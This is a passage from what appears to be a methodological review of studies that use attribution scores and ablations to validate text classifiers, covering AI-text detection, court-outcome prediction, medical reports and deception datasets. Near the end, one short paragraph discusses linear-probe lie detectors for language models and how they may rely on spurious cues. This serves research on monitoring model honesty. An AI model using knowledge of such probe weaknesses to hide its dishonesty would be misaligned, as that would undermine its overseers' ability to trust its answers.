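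Sentence length may explain part of the drop, and it could be a genuine feature of a model's writing. Splitting and joining sentences without changing the other words would test whether T5-Sentinel relies on sentence length, and replacing commas with dashes would test whether it relies on the punctuation marks themselves. Unfamiliar input may also explain part of the drop, since T5-Sentinel was trained on punctuated text.

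Another concern is that Chen and colleagues collected the models' texts in different ways. GPT-3.5 and PaLM rephrased human articles, LLaMA continued articles from their first 75 tokens, and the GPT-2 texts came from an existing dataset. T5-Sentinel may therefore have learned to distinguish rephrasing from continuation, and neither punctuation tests nor attribution scores would reveal this. A simple check would be to test it on article continuations from all the models.

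### Clerks' notes in court records

In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a transformer to predict what will happen at the next hearing in a criminal case. Their data cover 2,533 cases from one US city and 20 possible outcomes, such as a guilty plea or a bond. The inputs include the clerk's notes from earlier hearings, the charges, and the defendant's race, gender and age. They wanted to know whether the model relies on the facts of the case or on demographics.

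They used three checks. In the ablation, they removed some of the inputs and measured how many outcomes the model got right when told how many to choose:

| Inputs | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| all | 57.2% |
| no demographics | 56.8% |
| no earlier outcomes | 56.9% |
| no clerks' notes | 53.4% |
| neither notes nor earlier outcomes | 51.0% |
| random choice based on how common each outcome is | 18.1% |

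Integrated gradients also ranked the notes first, with the demographics far below them. Finally, Rosen and Culotta changed one attribute of the defendant at a time. This changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.32 percentage points for the number of earlier cases, 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race. They conclude that the notes are the dominant source of information and that the model relies more on legally relevant content than on demographics.

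The notes rank first in the ablation, but "dominant" is too strong, because removing them lowers the model's score by 3.8 points, about a tenth of its advantage over random choice. The notes and the earlier outcomes can partly replace each other, because Rosen and Culotta extracted the outcomes from the notes with text-matching rules. The model keeps most of its advantage even without either.

The integrated gradients result is harder to interpret because the notes enter the model as 768 values and the demographics as 32, and an input with more values tends to get a larger total attribution. Rosen and Culotta warn about this in an appendix. The last column below shows each total divided by the number of values in that input.

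| Input | Total attribution | Numbers | Attribution per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| clerks' notes | 110.7 | 768 | 0.14 |
| current charges | 42.0 | 192 | 0.22 |
| earlier charges | 18.8 | 192 | 0.10 |
| demographics | 3.6 | 32 | 0.11 |
| number of earlier cases | 0.4 | 1 | 0.43 |

After dividing, the notes no longer stand out, but this is only a rough correction. Rosen and Culotta instead standardise the totals within each outcome, which leaves the inputs in the same order. Adding the scores with their signs would be better because, by completeness, each total then equals that input's share of the prediction, however many numbers the input contains.

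The model's input excludes the notes of the hearing it has to predict, which rules out the simplest way the notes could leak the outcome. But the outcome labels also come from clerks' notes. If a clerk uses wording that the labelling rules miss, the outcome is absent from the data, and the model could learn to predict fewer outcomes after that clerk's notes. Rosen and Culotta found no wrong labels in the 100 entries they checked, but they say they cannot tell how many events the rules missed.

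The bond amounts are a more definite problem. The court database stores one bond total per case, which includes later changes, so the model's input may include the result of a decision that had not been made at the time of the prediction. The published ablation does not test the model without bond amounts.

The notes could also serve as a proxy for demographics. A pronoun reveals gender, for example, and a request for an interpreter may hint at ethnicity. Rosen and Culotta changed a defendant's race without changing the notes, so any such clues remained. The small effect of race therefore shows that the model hardly uses the race field, but it could still be using clues to race in the notes. To test this, they could train a classifier to predict race from the notes and then edit out the words it relies on. They caution that their results don't show whether the model makes more errors for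 some groups than for others.

### Top words that only look sensible

Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect seven qualities, such as leadership, in short essays by college applicants. Their main concern was bias against disadvantaged groups. Using an attribution tool, they found that "president", "leader" and "captain" were top words for leadership, and they call this result "reasonable evidence of face validity". They did not remove these words to see whether the scores changed.

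Their main conclusions do not depend on the word list. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with research assistants' ratings of the same quality and 0.01 with their ratings of other qualities. Demographic groups' scores differed by an average of only 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 on standardised tests. These results support the claim that the model reproduces human ratings without adding much demographic bias.

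A reasonable-looking list of top words is only limited evidence that the model understands the essays. Lira and colleagues report that the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" gets an extremely high score for prosocial purpose. "Donated" and "shelter" would look reasonable on a list of top words, so the list would not reveal this fault.

In *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether kidney tumours were malignant from the text of scan reports and other medical records. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Removing the report text lowered their best model's AUC from 0.813 to 0.779, so the text seems to add some information.

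Fan and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank words, and the top ones included "greater", "irregularly" and "huge". They cite earlier research linking irregular tumour edges to more aggressive cancer, and suggest that the model captures clinically validated markers. But they tested the text only as a whole, not these individual words. They also added up absolute values, so a word that counts towards "benign" can rank as high as one that counts towards "malignant". The ranking therefore cannot support their description of the top words as signs of malignancy.

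The most serious possible artefact is the radiologist's opinion. Fan and colleagues left diagnostic terms in the reports, and for most patients the label came from diagnosis codes, which may depend on the same scans. The model could then score well by repeating the radiologist's opinion. Pathology reports confirmed the labels of 89 patients, but these included only eight of the study's 255 benign tumour cases. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Retraining without the diagnostic terms would show how much the model's performance depends on them.

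In *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts*, Teferra and Rose (2023) used a transformer to predict from transcripts of five-minute speeches whether the speaker had scored above the threshold on an anxiety questionnaire. Its AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for a logistic regression on word categories. They used integrated gradients to find influential words, then read the surrounding text to work out why those words mattered. This gave them plausible explanations, but they did not test any of them.

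The word "I" counted towards anxiety in 88% of its high-scoring occurrences and against it in the other 12%. The paper explains the 88% by saying that anxious people focus on themselves. For cases where "I" is the first word of the speech and counts against anxiety, it suggests that confident people start by introducing themselves. Because the paper can explain either direction, almost any result would have seemed to make sense.

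Teferra and Rose's explanation of pauses conflicts with their own data. The transcription software writes a full stop for each silent pause, and full stops counted against anxiety in 80% of high-scoring cases. Teferra and Rose relate this to earlier findings that anxious people pause less. Yet in the same transcripts, more frequent full stops went with slightly higher anxiety scores (a correlation of 0.12). The model may be using pauses to correct for something else, as with a suppressor variable, but Teferra and Rose do not consider this. Deleting pauses from some transcripts and adding them to others would at least show whether the model responds to them as the attribution scores suggest.

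### Removing the top words from brain-scan orders

In *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to assign doctors' orders for brain scans to one of ten scanning protocols. BERT reached an F1 of 0.89. They ranked words with integrated gradients and tested the ranking with erasure, which means deleting words and measuring performance again. Deleting the top-ranked words lowered F1 to 0.62, while deleting the lowest-ranked ones lowered it only to 0.86.

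This shows that the ranking reflects, at least roughly, which words the classifier relies on. Deleting random words would have been a fairer comparison than deleting the lowest-ranked ones, which are the least likely to matter. Erasure also doesn't show whether the classifier relies on genuine signals or artefacts.

Talebi and colleagues had a radiologist rate each word as a strong influence on the choice of protocol (1), a slight one (0.5) or none (0). They averaged the ratings for each protocol and compared them with BERT's top five words. For brain tumours, both lists had words about cancer and its treatment, but BERT's also had "rule" and "date". "Rule" probably comes from "rule out", a stock phrase in medical orders. For seizures, BERT's list left out parts of the brain that the radiologist considered important, such as the hippocampus.

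Talebi and colleagues attribute "rule" and "date" to bias. They could have tested this by deleting or replacing the two words, but did not report doing so. The evidence supports their conclusion that BERT identifies many relevant words, but does not establish that the classifier depends on "rule" and "date" or reasons like a radiologist. One radiologist's ratings are also weak evidence of which words matter, and all the orders came from one hospital, whose doctors may phrase them similarly.

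### Deception and data collected another way

Many studies have reported that classifiers can detect lies in written text. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) suspected that much of this success came from artefacts. In some datasets, for example, the honest reviews come from real customers, while researchers asked other people to write the fake ones. A classifier could then learn to distinguish the two groups of writers instead of truth from lies.

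DEFABEL consists of three new datasets, two in German and one in English. Participants wrote an argument for a statement they were given and reported whether they believed the statement. An argument counts as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement is true. In two of the datasets, participants reported their belief before and after writing, in case the task had changed their minds.

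Some classifiers did well on the older datasets, but the same kinds of model stayed near chance on all three versions of DEFABEL. The researchers also measured features that psychologists associate with lying, such as using fewer first-person pronouns. These features barely correlated with deception on DEFABEL. Some correlated weakly with it on the older datasets, but the useful features differed from one dataset to the next.

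This inconsistency is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, since a general sign of lying should appear in more than one dataset. The drop to near chance is harder to interpret because DEFABEL could be a harder task. Arguing for a statement one does not believe may leave fewer traces than inventing a hotel stay. The drop strongly suggests that the earlier results do not apply to deception in general, but it does not identify the artefacts behind them. A more direct test would collect a second set of reviews under different conditions, with the same people writing both the honest and the fake ones.

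Lie detectors for language models raise the same concern. They are often linear probes trained to separate honest from dishonest answers. If the dishonest training examples also differ in topic or wording, the probe may rely on that difference instead of on honesty. Researchers studied spurious correlations of this kind in lie-detection probes in 2026.

### What to report

These cases suggest five things that a study should include when it uses word weights or attribution scores to validate a classifier:

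1. A list of suspected artefacts, written before anyone looks at the scores, with the result that would count as evidence of each. Teferra and Rose could then have found that a prediction about "I" or about pauses was wrong. For tumour reports, the list would start with diagnostic terms.
2. Both ends of the ranking, with signs and word frequencies. Sun and colleagues found that Claude uses "the" and "and" much less often than the other chat models, but their published list has only the ten phrases with the largest weights for each model. A word that a model avoids would be at the other end.
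3. A control model, such as one trained on shuffled labels or on data without the suspected artefact. If its top words invite equally convincing stories, the stories about the real classifier are not evidence.
4. An intervention on the suspected words themselves, compared with the same change to random words. The study should say whether it retrained the classifier, because only tests on the original one measure its reliance. Where deletion leaves unnatural text, counterfactual edits are a better choice.
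5. Accuracy on data that other people collected in a different way, next to the majority rate for those data. For the brain-scan classifier, this could be orders from another hospital, and for T5-Sentinel, texts that every model wrote from the same prompts. If accuracy falls, the researchers should repeat the interventions on the new data to find out whether an artefact or a harder task is responsible.
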